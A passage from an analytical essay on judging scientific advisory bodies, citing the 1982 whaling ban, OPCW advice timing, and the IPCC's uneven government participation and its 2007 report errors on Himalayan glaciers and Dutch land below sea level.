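Governments can also reject good advice. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission banned commercial whaling even though its scientific committee had recommended a more selective approach. Andresen and colleagues attribute the decision to a conflict over values. Choosing different biologists would hardly have settled whether people should kill whales. So if an advisory body scores low on use, the organiser should ask governments why they rejected its advice before changing its members.

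How quickly advice is needed depends on the decision it informs. Four months was fast enough for the OPCW board's answer on nerve agents, since governments then took another sixteen months to act. The same delay might be too long for advice on whether a company should release an AI model next week.

### Two checks on the IPCC

The IPCC has published enough about itself, and attracted enough researchers, for an outsider to try two of these checks.

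Hughes's figures for the approval sessions of the IPCC's sixth assessment provide a first test of fairness. India, Saudi Arabia, the United States and the 27 members of the European Union made up about 15 per cent of the 195 member governments but, together with the EU's own delegation, made 59 per cent of the recorded interventions. The other 165 governments made 41 per cent, so the IPCC narrowly fails the check. The result for small countries is worse than this suggests, because the 165 include active delegations such as Britain, China and Japan.

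Counting interventions is a crude way to measure influence, since one sentence from a delegate may change a text more than ten speeches. But the figures do show that some governments had little voice even though every government had a seat. The authors are a separate group, and a list of their names does not show how much each of them drafted, so someone would still have to find that out.

The 2007 report on impacts had a mixed result on quality. It failed the second part of the check because it included a claim about Himalayan glaciers that reviewers had questioned. It also stated that 55 per cent of the Netherlands lies below sea level, using wording supplied by a Dutch government agency, when the correct figure is 26 per cent. In 2010 the same agency examined the report's regional chapters and found no errors that undermined the main conclusions, although it wanted clearer support for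 some of them. The report therefore passed the first part of the check, according to an agency that had reason to be careful but was not fully independent, since it had supplied one of the errors.

The glacier error looks more like a gap in expertise than a problem with nationality. It appeared in a chapter on Asia. The IPCC's separate group on physical science, which had glacier specialists among its authors, did not make the same claim. Better contact between the two groups might have been enough to catch the error.

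Andresen and colleagues note that the next assessment caused no major controversy and think the IPCC had dealt with its main weaknesses. That is plausible, but the lack of controversy may only mean fewer people were looking. A random sample from each assessment would be better evidence. It could also test the fear that wider membership lowers quality, because the IPCC drew its authors more widely for the sixth assessment than for the fifth. A comparison going back to 2007 would be harder to interpret because the IPCC also tightened its review procedures after the 2010 inquiry.
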